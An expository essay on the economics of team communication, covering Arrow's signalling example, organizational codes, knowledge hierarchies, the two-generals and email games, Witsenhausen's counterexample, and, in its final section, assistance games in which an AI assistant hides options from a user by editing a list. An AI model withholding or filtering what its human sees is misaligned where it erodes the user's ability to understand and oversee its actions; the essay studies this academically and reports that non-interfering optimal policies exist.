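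*P*₁(*x**) × … × *P*ₙ(*x**) = *w*₁*P*₁(*x**) + … + *w*ₙ*P*ₙ(*x**),

where *P*ᵢ(*x**) is the probability that supply *i* is larger than *x**. The left side is the expected gain in output from raising the ceiling by a small unit, and the right side is the expected loss from the other uses.

Suppose there are two managers, each supply is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 tonnes, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both 0.25. The ceiling is then 50 tonnes. Arrow also considered letting the managers send partial information to a centre, which would work out a new ceiling and send it back. In this example, if each manager reports only whether their supply is above or below 50, the centre should set the ceiling at 75 when both are above, 33 when one is, and 25 when neither is.

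| What the managers communicate | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.4 |
| One tells the other their exact supply | 38.0 |
| Each reports "above 50" or "below 50" to the centre | 38.0 |
| Each tells the other their exact supply | 41.7 |

The first exact message adds about 2.5 and the second adds about 3.7. If each message costs 3, sending one is not worthwhile but sending both is, because together they add 6.25 and cost 6. A team that considered one message at a time would send neither. Arrow regarded the choice of signals as important but difficult. The gain from a signal can be calculated in any given case, but he found little to say about it in general.

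Prices would not reduce the communication needed in Arrow's example, although economists had long admired markets for coordinating people who know little about one another. The managers have fixed supplies, so they would reveal everything they had as soon as prices were first announced.

### Precise words for common cases

A team whose members can report only "above 50" or "below 50" has a vocabulary of two words. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) asked which words a team should have if its members can learn only a few. They found that an efficient code has precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones.

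One of their illustrations is a general practitioner who refers patients to a specialist. They can learn at most *K* words, and each word stands for a group of illnesses. The specialist then has to find out which illness in the group the patient has, which takes longer for larger groups. If the practitioner uses word *k* with probability *p*ₖ, and that word covers *n*ₖ illnesses, the expected cost of diagnosis is

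*D* = *p*₁*d*(*n*₁) + … + *p*ₖ*d*(*n*ₖ), summed over all *K* words,

where *d*(*n*) is the cost of sorting through *n* illnesses. Suppose there are three illnesses and two words, and *d*(*n*) is simply *n*. The most common illness, with probability *p*, should have its own word, and the other two should share one. The cost is then *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*. Two words are therefore more useful in a clinic where one illness dominates than in a clinic where all three are equally common.

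Two clinics with different patients would choose different codes.

| | Illness A | Illness B | Illness C | Cost with its own code | Cost with a shared code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Second clinic | 10% | 50% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If each clinic had its own code, the first would give A a separate word and the second would give B one. If the clinics are the same size and share a code, the separate word should go to C, which is the most common illness overall but not the most common in either clinic.

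They may still want to share a code so that they can treat each other's patients. In an example from Crémer and colleagues, adapted here to the clinics, each specialist can treat one patient a day. Each practitioner refers no patients with probability *r*, two with probability *r*, and one otherwise. Working apart, the clinics treat 2(1 − *r*) patients a day on average. If a specialist with no patients can take one from the other clinic, they treat 2(1 − *r* + *r*²). With *r* = 1/4, sharing raises the average from 1.5 to 1.625. If each treatment is worth 1 and each unit of diagnosis costs *μ*, the clinics should share a code when

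1.625(1 − 1.6*μ*) > 1.5(1 − 1.5*μ*),

which is true when *μ* is less than about 0.36. Above that, the extra time spent on diagnosis outweighs the extra patients.

They could also hire a translator, who understands both codes and steps in only when a patient moves between clinics. Crémer and colleagues found that if the translator is cheap enough, a shared code is best when diagnosis costs are low, a translator when they are intermediate, and separate clinics when they are high. They suggest that managers often act as translators, so a firm that adopts common terms may need fewer layers of management.

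A third option is for one specialist to learn a different dialect for each clinic, but in their model this is never best. The specialist can learn only *K* words in total, so each dialect would have to be small, and a single *K*-word code would serve both clinics better. They concede that this result is too strong. In practice people can learn more words at some cost, and a few local terms may be worth having.

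Separate codes can be disastrous when two groups have to coordinate. In April 1994, two United States Air Force fighters shot down two Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone aboard. Crémer and colleagues, drawing on a study by Scott Snook, report that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and Army pilots did not. The Air Force pilots did not expect American helicopters in the no-fly zone, and the Army pilots did not think they were breaking the rules by being there.

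### Passing on the exceptional cases

Knowledge, like vocabulary, takes effort to acquire, so a team can also save effort by having only some members learn about rare problems. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to someone trained to solve harder ones, who may pass the hardest on again. The team needs less training but spends more time handling questions.

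Suppose *n* assistants each see *N* patients a month, and a share *s* of the patients have an unusual illness. Keeping one person trained in unusual illnesses takes *c* hours a month, and putting a case to a consultant takes *h* hours. Training every assistant takes *nc* hours a month, while training only a consultant and referring the unusual cases takes *c* + *nNsh*. With ten assistants, 100 patients each, 5 per cent unusual cases and *c* = 20, training everyone takes 200 hours. If *h* = 2, using a consultant takes 20 + 50 × 2 = 120 hours, so the assistants should pass unusual cases on. If *h* = 4, using a consultant takes 220 hours, so they should all learn to handle the cases themselves.

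Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted a later version of the model to data on lawyers in the United States. They estimated that working in knowledge hierarchies raises the industry's output by at least 30 per cent. They inferred this figure from lawyers' earnings and how their offices were organised, so it depends on the model being right.

Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, looked at the time people need to absorb what others send them. People who specialise in one kind of information process it faster, but then somebody has to put the pieces together. Suppose a hospital receives *m* blood reports and *m* scans a day. One person reading both kinds needs *t*₂ minutes for each, and a specialist needs only *t*₁. If two specialists divide the work, one of them must spend *λ* minutes absorbing the other's summary. Dividing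 it saves time when

2*m*(*t*₂ − *t*₁) > *λ*.

With *t*₂ = 3, *t*₁ = 2 and *λ* = 15, specialising saves time with ten reports of each kind but not with five.

Bolton and Dewatripont concluded that efficient networks are centralised and that people should delegate tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded themselves. They also found that information should pass through a similar number of people on its way to the top, wherever it starts. In the 1992 version of the paper, they described designing a firm as deciding who may communicate with whom. Ten people who all keep in touch with each other have 45 connections to maintain, but they have only nine if everyone else reports to one of them.

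### Why poor communication makes work rigid

In both of these theories, easier communication encourages people to specialise because it helps them combine their work. Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, showed that it can have the opposite effect. They pointed out that a team's members can coordinate either by agreeing on a plan in advance and keeping to it, or by adapting to what each of them learns and telling the others.

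When team members adapt their work without telling each other, they coordinate poorly. Dessein and Santos quote an account of camera design at Kodak, where groups worked on different parts at the same time. Groups often improved their own part without telling the others, and the parts then failed to fit together.

In their model a team has *n* tasks. The worker on each task sees how far local conditions differ from normal, a distance *δ*, and chooses how far to depart from the plan, a distance *a*. Workers on other tasks have to match *a*. Each understands the message about it with probability *p*, and otherwise assumes that conditions are normal. If the first worker also does some of the other tasks, those need no message. With *t* tasks per worker, the expected loss from poor adaptation and poor coordination is

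*φ*(*a* − *δ*)² + *β*(*n* − *t*)(1 − *p*)*a*²,

where *φ* is the importance of adapting and *β* the importance of coordinating. The best departure from the plan is therefore

*a* = *φδ* / [*φ* + *β*(*n* − *t*)(1 − *p*)].

Suppose there are 12 tasks with one worker on each, and *φ* and *β* are both 1. If nobody understands the messages, each worker should make only 8 per cent of the change that would suit local conditions. The figure rises to 15 per cent when half the messages are understood and to 48 per cent when 90 per cent are. A worker who follows the plan despite having better local knowledge may therefore be doing what is best for the team.

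The team can also choose *t*. Broad jobs make coordination easier, but people lose the benefits of specialising. In one of Dessein and Santos's examples there are 12 tasks, *φ* is 3, *β* is 1, local conditions have a variance of 2, and the labour cost of each task is *t*/(12 − *t*). Their formulas give these results:

| Chance that a message gets across | Best number of tasks per worker | Share of the ideal local change that workers make |
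|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 21% |
| 20% | 2 | 27% |
| 50% | 4 | 43% |
| 80% | 3 | 63% |
| 95% | 1 | 85% |

When communication is very poor, workers mostly keep to the plan, so there is little to gain from giving them several tasks. As communication improves, they can adapt more, and broad jobs help them adapt without confusing one another. When communication is nearly perfect, they no longer need broad jobs, and specialising is better again. The gain from broad jobs is small in this example. With communication at 50 per cent, giving each worker four tasks instead of one reduces the total cost by only about 1 per cent.

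Dessein and Santos cite studies finding that firms that adopted information technology also tended to give workers broader jobs and more autonomy. This pattern fits their theory better than the view that better communication always leads to more specialisation, but it doesn't show that better communication caused the change.

Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016) argue in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* that a team with little attention to spare should concentrate it on a few tasks. The formula for *a* suggests why. Take the 12 tasks again with *φ* = *β* = 1, and suppose the team can understand either every message about one task or half the messages about each of two. If it splits its attention, each of the two workers makes 15 per cent of the ideal change. If it attends only to the first task, the first worker can make the whole change and the second still makes 8 per cent.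 The team does better to let one task adapt fully and run the other almost entirely by plan.

### When both sides have to make an effort

So far the cost of a message has been fixed. Dewatripont and Tirole (2005), in *Modes of Communication*, let it depend on both the speaker and the listener, since an explanation can fail because the speaker was careless or because the listener wasn't paying attention. In the paper's basic model, the listener understands with probability *xy*, where *x* is the speaker's effort and *y* is the listener's. Each bears the cost of their own effort.

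Suppose the assistant explains a treatment to the doctor, who must understand it to carry it out. If the assistant puts in effort *x* and the doctor puts in effort *y*, the doctor understands with probability *xy*. Success is worth 6 to each of them, but effort reduces the assistant's payoff by 5*x*³ and the doctor's by 5*y*³. The assistant chooses *x* to maximize 6*xy* − 5*x*³, and the doctor chooses *y* to maximize 6*xy* − 5*y*³. They both choose 0.4, so the doctor understands only 16 per cent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.64. If both instead maximized their total payoff, 12*xy* − 5*x*³ − 5*y*³, they would choose 0.8. The doctor would then understand 64 per cent of the time, and each would have an expected payoff of 1.28.

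Dewatripont and Tirole say this problem arises even in a team, but by "team" they mean people who agree about decisions and outcomes. The doctor and assistant still have a conflict of interest, because each would like the other to do more of the work. If they fully shared one payoff, it would include both people's efforts, and the best joint plan would be an equilibrium.

The conflict can also end communication altogether. Suppose they can talk only after preparation that lowers each one's payoff by 0.7. Neither would prepare in order to gain 0.64, so they would stop talking, although each could still get 1.28 − 0.7 = 0.58 if both maximized their total payoff.

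Communication can also fail even when both sides share a single payoff. Neither gains by putting in effort if the other doesn't, so zero effort on both sides is always an equilibrium. Babbling is an equilibrium for the same reason, but here silence also saves effort.

Dewatripont and Tirole's most surprising result does need diverging interests. It concerns decisions that the listener can approve without understanding them. Suppose the assistant always wants the doctor to adopt a treatment, which is worth either 10 or −10 to the doctor. If the chance that it is worth 10 is 49 per cent, the doctor will adopt it only after understanding a convincing explanation. If the doctor understands the explanation half the time, the doctor's expected payoff is 0.49 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.45, before subtracting the cost of listening. If the chance is 51 per cent, the doctor would approve the treatment without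 an explanation, so the assistant stops giving one. The doctor's expected payoff falls to 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2, even though their interests have moved slightly closer together.

An assistant with exactly the doctor's payoff would explain its advice whenever the improvement in the decision was worth both people's time. Often no explanation would be necessary. If the assistant knew everything that mattered to the choice, it could just say "give medicine B", because the doctor would have no reason to doubt the advice.

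## What if neither can be sure that a message arrived?

An assistant who knows the right treatment can tell the doctor "give medicine B", but the message may get lost. If the assistant then prepares diet B and the doctor, who has heard nothing, gives medicine A, the patient gets no benefit. The doctor could confirm each message, but the confirmations may get lost too.

### Two generals

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse such a puzzle, the *coordinated attack problem*, which they trace to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two generals are camped on separate hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless certain that the other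 will too.

Suppose the first general sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives. The first general doesn't know it arrived, so the second sends a confirmation. Now the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so the second can't be certain that the first will attack. If the first confirms the confirmation, the first is left with the same doubt.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. Suppose that under some plan both generals attack after a certain number of messages arrive, and neither ever attacks alone. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so would attack even if it hadn't. The other general must then attack without it too, so the generals didn't need that message. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on until they attack without any messages at all, which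 is impossible because they started without a plan.

The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Halpern and Moses show that under any plan that rules out lone attacks, the generals can attack only when the attack is common knowledge. Each delivered message adds only one level of knowledge. When any message may get lost, messages can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have arisen without them. Two people with accurate clocks can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but not that an email arrived.

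A public announcement can supply every level of "I know that you know" at once. Suppose two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is. Both say no. Each then realizes that the other must have seen a muddy forehead, so when he asks again, both say yes. If he had told each child in private, they would have learned nothing useful.

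The proof that two generals can't guarantee a coordinated attack doesn't depend on their payoffs, so it also applies when they share one payoff. But a team aims for the highest expected payoff, and it may do better by accepting a small risk that one general attacks alone than by never attacking.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) states the problem in terms of probabilities and payoffs. Its players send emails, but *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes the same game with generals.

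Suppose the enemy is prepared with probability 0.2, and only the first general knows whether it is. If the enemy is unprepared, the first general sends a message, the second confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability *e* = 0.1. A general who doesn't attack gets 0. A general who attacks gets 1 if the enemy is unprepared and the other general attacks too, and −2 otherwise. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than two-thirds.

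1. Suppose the second general hears nothing. Either the enemy is prepared, which has probability 0.2, or the first message got lost, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The enemy is therefore 71 per cent likely to be prepared, and the second general stays put.
2. Suppose the first general knows that the enemy is unprepared but gets no confirmation. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.1, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. There is a 53 per cent chance that the second general has heard nothing and will stay put. Attacking is worth at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.58, so the first general stays put too.
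3. Suppose the second general gets the first message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. There is a 53 per cent chance that the confirmation got lost, in which case the first general will stay put. So the second general does too.

The same step applies after any number of messages, so neither general ever attacks. More reliable messages would not help, because when a general gets no reply, the chance that his last message was lost, rather than the reply to it, is 1/(2 − *e*), which is always more than half.

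Both generals would gain from a binding promise to attack as soon as they know the enemy is unprepared. The first would expect a payoff of 0.56 and the second 0.72. Without such a promise, the first general would back out whenever no confirmation came.

### When the generals share the loss

In Rubinstein's game, when one general attacks alone, only that general loses anything. Suppose instead that both generals lose 2 whenever an attack fails, which makes this a common-payoff game. The table shows the first general's position when no confirmation has arrived and the second general will attack after receiving any message.

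| First general's choice | If the message got lost (53%) | If the confirmation got lost (47%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | −2 | 1 | −0.58 |
| Stay put, separate losses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay put, shared loss | 0 | −2 | −0.95 |

When the generals share the loss, staying put is no longer safe, because the second general may be attacking alone. The first general should now attack if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the second will.

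"Act once you know" is then an equilibrium. A general who has received any message knows that the other will attack, so he should attack too. A second general who has heard nothing expects −1.14 from attacking and −0.57 from staying put, so he should stay put. Morris and Shin show that this rule is the best joint plan when messages are reliable enough, and it is the team optimum in this example.

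| Joint plan | Expected shared payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither ever attacks | 0 |
| The first attacks if the enemy is unprepared; the second always attacks | 0.40 |
| Each attacks after receiving at least one message | 0.50 |
| Each attacks once they know the enemy is unprepared | 0.56 |
| The same, if messages never got lost | 0.80 |

Waiting for a confirmation lowers the expected payoff. It doesn't remove the risk of a lone attack, because the confirmation may get lost. Waiting also isn't an equilibrium, because if the second general will attack after one message, the first does better to attack without waiting for a reply. The reasoning that stopped the original generals from attacking now works in reverse, removing the need for confirmations one by one.

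If a failed attack costs *L* instead of 2, acting once you know is better than never attacking when *e*, the chance that a message is lost, is less than 1/(*L* + 1). Even when *L* is 100, acting is better if fewer than about 1 per cent of messages get lost.

Never attacking is still an equilibrium, because if one general attacks alone, both lose 2. The team can therefore get stuck in this dominated equilibrium, but unreliable messages no longer make this unavoidable.

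Uncertain delays cause a similar problem. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, either at once or a moment later with equal probability, and the generals have no synchronized clocks. Each general gains steadily while both attack an unprepared enemy, but a general who attacks alone loses at a faster rate. The first general wants to wait until the second has certainly started, and the second wants to wait until the first has, so neither ever starts. If they shared the loss, the first could attack on sending the message and the second on receiving it, even though the first would be only 50 per cent sure that the second had started.

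### How much shared belief is enough?

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a weaker standard than common knowledge. For a given probability *p*, such as 0.9, a fact is *common p-belief* if each person assigns it a probability of at least *p*, assigns a probability of at least *p* to all the others doing the same, and so on without end. Common knowledge corresponds to *p* = 1.

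Morris and Shin use this idea to explain why the original generals fail. With separate losses, the generals can attack in equilibrium if it is common *p*-belief, with *p* at two-thirds, that the enemy is unprepared. But when confirmations go back and forth, it never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* of one-half or more, however many messages arrive. When the loss is shared, *p* need only be 0.4. One delivered message is then enough, because the first general, even without a reply, still thinks there is a 47 per cent chance that it got through.

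The original generals could also succeed by giving up confirmations. If the first general sends one message and expects no reply, silence doesn't suggest that the message was lost, and the first general is 90 per cent sure that it arrived. In one equilibrium, both then attack whenever the message arrives. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, found a similar equilibrium when messages are voluntary and costly, and another in which the players ignore messages.

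Other channels can work too. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, who can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. If the mediator's message to each general had an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost, a general who received one would be 90 per cent sure that the other had too. Coles and Shorrer show in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* that players may also be able to act together if their messages tend to arrive or fail together.

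A team may not need a good channel. Morris and Shin show that if the enemy is prepared with probability *d*, and the loss *L* is shared, some equilibrium has both generals attacking with probability at least 1 − *d*(*L* + 1), whatever the communication system. With *d* = 0.01 and *L* = 2, that is 97 per cent. The result assumes a common prior, and the guarantee is weak when the enemy is often prepared. With *d* = 0.2 and the same *L*, it is only 40 per cent, while attacking once you know the enemy is unprepared achieves 72 per cent in the example above.

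Giving people more similar information does not always help them coordinate. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, consider two depositors who each see a good, middling or bad signal about their bank. More correlated signals can make it rare for one depositor to see a good signal when the other sees a bad one. But a depositor with a middling signal may then think the other's is more likely to be good, and so be less willing to join a run on the bank. Coordination depends on how likely each person thinks it is, given their own signal, that the other has seen the same one.

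### Choosing from a continuous range

Common *p*-belief may not be enough when people can choose any point on a scale. In Morris and Shin's example, the generals are now at peace and want to meet on a long street, with an open-air bar at 0 and an indoor restaurant at 1. Dry and wet weather are equally likely, and both generals prefer the bar when it is dry and the restaurant when it is wet. One general sees the weather, and the other sees a forecast that is right, say, 90 per cent of the time.

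Each general loses the square of the distance between the two of them, and also gains or loses an amount that depends on the weather and the other general's location, but not on their own. Each therefore goes to the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by how likely each place is. This makes the distance between the first general's dry-weather and wet-weather spots 0.8 times the distance between the second's, and the second's 0.8 times the first's. Both can be true only if both distances are zero, so the generals ignore the weather. The same happens however accurate the forecast is, unless it is perfect. Morris and Shin suggest that this may help to explain why conventions, including the meanings of sentences, tend to be simple.

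This failure also depends on the payoffs. If both generals received the average of their two payoffs, each would consider how their choice affects the other. It would then be an equilibrium for each to go to the bar when it looks dry and to the restaurant when it looks wet, with an expected payoff of 0.35 instead of 0.

### Sharing signals across a network

*Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies people who need to coordinate only with their neighbours in a very large network. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each person gets a private signal about them. Before acting, each person sees the signals of everyone within a certain number of steps in the network. Playing safe gives a payoff of 0. Taking a risk brings a gain if conditions are good and all of that person's neighbours take the risk too, and a loss otherwise.

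Suppose signals are right 80 per cent of the time, success is worth 1 and failure is worth −5. A person should take the risk only if it is at least 83 per cent likely to succeed. If people stand in a line and each sees the signals of everyone within 1,000 steps, they can all be almost certain what conditions are like, yet the only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe.

Someone far along the line who sees mostly bad signals plays safe. The next person back sees all but one of those signals, and the missing one is at least 20 per cent likely to be bad, whatever the others are. This person therefore can't be more than 80 per cent sure that their neighbour will take the risk, so they play safe too. The same reasoning applies to the next person back, and so on to everyone in the line, even someone who sees only good signals.

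On a two-dimensional grid, where each person has four neighbours, people can coordinate if they see far enough. Somebody who sees 1,000 steps in every direction misses about 2,000 of the signals that a neighbour sees. The overall pattern of 2,000 signals is easier to predict than a single one. If conditions are good, a person can be almost certain that enough of the missing signals are good to make the neighbour take the risk. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that efficient coordination is then possible for any required level of confidence short of certainty.

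In their model, only the person who takes a risk bears the loss from it. If the people in a long but finite line shared their total payoff, they could follow the rule "take the risk if most of the signals you see are good". When each person sees enough signals, nearly everyone makes the right choice and neighbours rarely differ, so the average payoff is close to the 0.5 they would get if they all knew the conditions. The team optimum is at least as good as this rule, and it is an equilibrium. When the payoff is shared, someone who is unsure about a neighbour has a reason to take the risk, because playing safe would make the attempt fail for every neighbour who took it.

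## Can actions take the place of messages, even by hiding something?

People who can't send a reliable message can sometimes inform the other person through an action that person will notice. For example, an assistant can tell the doctor whom to see first by putting that patient's chart on top of the pile. A team is *dynamic* if one member's action can change what another member observes. Radner's theorem covers only static teams, in which this never happens. In a dynamic team, an action may have two purposes, getting the work done and informing somebody, and the best action for one may be a poor choice for the other.

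### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Control engineers in the 1960s often assumed that linear rules were good enough whenever costs are quadratic and the random quantities are normal. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, pointed out that they had proved this only for a single controller with a perfect memory. He then described a problem with two controllers for which it is false. In hospital terms, it goes like this:

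1. A patient's blood pressure differs from its target by *x*₀, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The assistant sees *x*₀ exactly and changes the pressure by *u*₁, so the difference becomes *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁.
2. The doctor sees only a monitor reading, *y* = *x*₁ + *v*, where the error *v* is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. The doctor lowers the pressure by *u*₂, which leaves a difference of *x*₂ = *x*₁ − *u*₂.

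They both want to minimize the expected cost,

E[*k*²*u*₁² + *x*₂²].

The assistant has perfect information but an expensive treatment, and the doctor has a free treatment but imperfect information. Researchers usually study the case with *k* = 0.2 and *σ* = 5.

If the assistant does nothing, the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.962, even when the doctor makes the best guess from the reading. If the assistant removes the whole difference, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. Under the best linear rules, which are close to these two extremes, the assistant leaves either 95.8 or 4.2 per cent of the difference, the doctor multiplies the reading by a suitable constant, and the cost is 0.96 either way. Witsenhausen proved that if either of them uses one of these rules, the other cannot do better than the matching linear rule, so the linear plans are person-by-person optimal.

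In a static team with a concave payoff, that would make them team optima. But here the payoff isn't a concave function of the rules, because the assistant's rule affects what the doctor's readings mean. Halfway between the two linear plans, the assistant removes half of the difference, and the loss is 1.11 even if the doctor responds as well as possible.

Under Witsenhausen's alternative, the assistant moves the pressure to exactly 5 above the target if it starts above, and to exactly 5 below if it starts below. This moves a patient who is only 1 above the target further from it, which looks perverse, but it means the doctor only has to distinguish +5 from −5. Monitor error makes one look like the other less than once in a million readings, so the doctor can remove almost the whole difference without adding to the cost. The cost falls to 0.404, nearly all of it from the assistant's treatment.

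The assistant has used the patient's blood pressure to send a message. The doctor doesn't learn *x*₀ from it, but needs to know only *x*₁. Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust call this the dual role of control in *Optimal Gaussian Strategies for Vector-valued Witsenhausen Counterexample with Non-causal State Estimator*, meaning that the first controller has to steer the state with little effort and also make it easy to estimate.

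### Better rules

Moving the two levels closer together, to +3.99 and −3.99, lets the assistant make smaller changes on average, because the average size of *x*₀ is about 3.99. The doctor confuses the levels slightly more often, but the cost still falls to about 0.365 by the formulas that Zhao and colleagues give for two-level rules.

Using more levels helps more because the assistant can choose the nearest one and never has to move the patient far, but the levels must be far enough apart for the doctor to tell which one the assistant chose. Researchers also found it helpful to slope each level a little, so that the assistant moves extreme cases slightly less. *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014) collects the main results up to that time.

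| The assistant's rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Two levels (Witsenhausen) | 0.404 |
| Four levels | 0.190 |
| Five sloping levels | 0.1701 |
| Seven sloping levels | 0.1671 |
| Eight sloping levels | 0.1669 |

The last result comes from Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. Later work has improved on it slightly, and the lowest known cost is now about 0.167, roughly a sixth of the best linear cost.

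Nobody knows how much lower the cost could go. In a 2008 review of the problem, Yu-Chi Ho reported a belief that a solution from 2001 left no room for further improvement, but others have since found rules with slightly lower costs. *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016) cites a lower bound of about 0.013, and the best known cost is 12.5 times as high.

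Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, claim to have found exactly when linear rules are best. Linear rules are best for every positive *k* if *σ* is at most 1/2, meaning that the patient's pressure varies much less than the monitor's error. For a larger *σ*, they are best only when *k*, which sets the penalty on the assistant's treatment, is large enough. With *σ* = 5, their formula gives a threshold of about *k* = 1.98, nearly ten times the usual value.

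Below the threshold, they argue, the ratio of *x*₁ to *x*₀ under the assistant's best rule keeps rising and falling however large *x*₀ becomes, which rules out a very broad class of formulas. This would explain why researchers have been unable to write the solution down, but simple rules could still come extremely close to it. They also cite Mitter and Sahai's earlier finding that, for some values of *k* and *σ*, rules with levels can beat the best linear rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

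### When later members know what earlier members knew

The assistant has a reason to signal through blood pressure only because the doctor doesn't know *x*₀. If the doctor knew it too, the assistant could do nothing and the doctor could set *u*₂ = *x*₀, which would make the cost zero.

Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, turned this observation into a general condition. They let member *i*'s observation be

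*y*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ*x* + the sum of *D*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼ over earlier members *j*,

where *x* is the state, *a*ⱼ is the action of member *j*, and *H*ᵢ and *D*ᵢⱼ are fixed coefficients. If every *D*ᵢⱼ is zero, the team is static. The information is *partially nested* if, whenever one member's action affects what another observes, directly or through other people, the second member also knows everything that the first one knew when acting.

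In such a team, a later member who knows the earlier members' rules can work out what they did and subtract the effects of their actions from the observation, leaving only what depends on the state. The team therefore has the same information as a static team, and Radner's theorem applies. Ho and Chu proved that if the payoff is quadratic and strictly concave, and the random quantities are normal, the team has a single best joint plan, and its rules are linear.

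The members don't all have to know the same things. Suppose two control rooms each run one of two connected machines, and any action in one room affects the other machine a minute later. If the rooms share all their readings with a one-minute delay, the information is partially nested, because the readings behind an action reach the other room as soon as its effects do. If a third machine affects the first only through the second, its readings can take two minutes to reach the first room. In a chain of command, people at the same level don't need to tell each other anything, as long as their actions don't affect one another's observations and each subordinate knows what the superiors knew.

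Linear rules can also be best without this condition, for instance in Witsenhausen's problem when the assistant's treatment is very expensive. Lu and Li also cite Bansal and Başar's result that, in a related family of problems, linear rules are best whenever the cost contains no product of the two actions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product because the doctor has to match the pressure the assistant produces.

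Most teams spread over a large area don't satisfy the condition. Witsenhausen gave space missions and air traffic control as examples, since the stations are far apart and their links are slow, noisy or costly. A single controller with a poor memory can face the same difficulty, because they have to leave things in a state they will understand later.

### An assistant that removes lines from a list

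Assistance games don't usually satisfy Ho and Chu's condition either. The assistant can learn from the human's actions about a payoff that only the human knows, and it may have information that the human lacks. Emmons and colleagues study what a perfectly aligned assistant would hide from the human when each of them sees only part of the situation.

An assistant's action is *observation-interfering* if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another, in Blackwell's sense, if the human could simulate the second using only the first. The definition excludes cases where showing less has some practical benefit, such as saving time.

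In the paper's main example, a user wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors. The user asks the computer for a list of the available versions, but doesn't know which are compatible with the machine's other software. The assistant knows which versions are compatible, but not which are available. It can't send a message, but it can remove any versions from the list before the user sees it. The payoff is 1 if the user installs a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

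Suppose versions 1, 2 and 4 are available, and versions 2, 3 and 4 are compatible. If the assistant removes nothing, the user sees 1, 2 and 4 and may choose 1, which won't work. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, the user sees only 2 and 4, both of which work.

In Emmons and colleagues' formal version, every combination with at least one suitable version is equally likely. A user who sees the full list can do no better than pick an available version at random, which works about 53 per cent of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, any version left on the list will work. Only one of the assistant's 1,024 possible actions, removing nothing, doesn't interfere, and every optimal joint plan uses some of the others. The user doesn't have to understand what the assistant is doing, and can choose from the list as if it were unaltered.

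### Single actions and whole policies

This is consistent with the earlier result that extra detail can't lower a team's best payoff. The two seem to conflict only if we ignore what the user knows about the assistant's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

The shorter list gives less information than the full one to a user who knows only that some versions are missing, but a user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns which available versions will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore define a second kind of interference, at the level of policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world and on rewards would tell more to a human who knows how the assistant's actions depend on what it sees. Removing incompatible versions interferes at the level of actions but not policies.

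The paper illustrates the difference with a thermometer that shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold, and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An assistant with a good estimate of the temperature could replace the number with that estimate. Each replacement, taken alone, destroys the original reading. But somebody who knows the assistant does this learns the approximate temperature, not just whether it is warm or cold.

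Doing less can also interfere at the level of policies. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, it could show the human this by visibly trying to open it. Trying changes nothing else, so an assistant that doesn't try withholds information. (Waiting can also be a signal, when an assistant would have gone ahead if it had known something different.)

Emmons and colleagues proved that every such game has an optimal joint plan without interference at the level of policies. If the assistant's policy in an optimal plan does interfere, a more informative policy with the same other effects can replace it. The human can then blur the new observations to match the old ones and act as before, so the payoff is the same. There may be infinitely many policies, each more informative than the last, so they also had to show that the replacements can end. They did this by choosing an optimal policy that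 leaves the human with the least uncertainty about the state.

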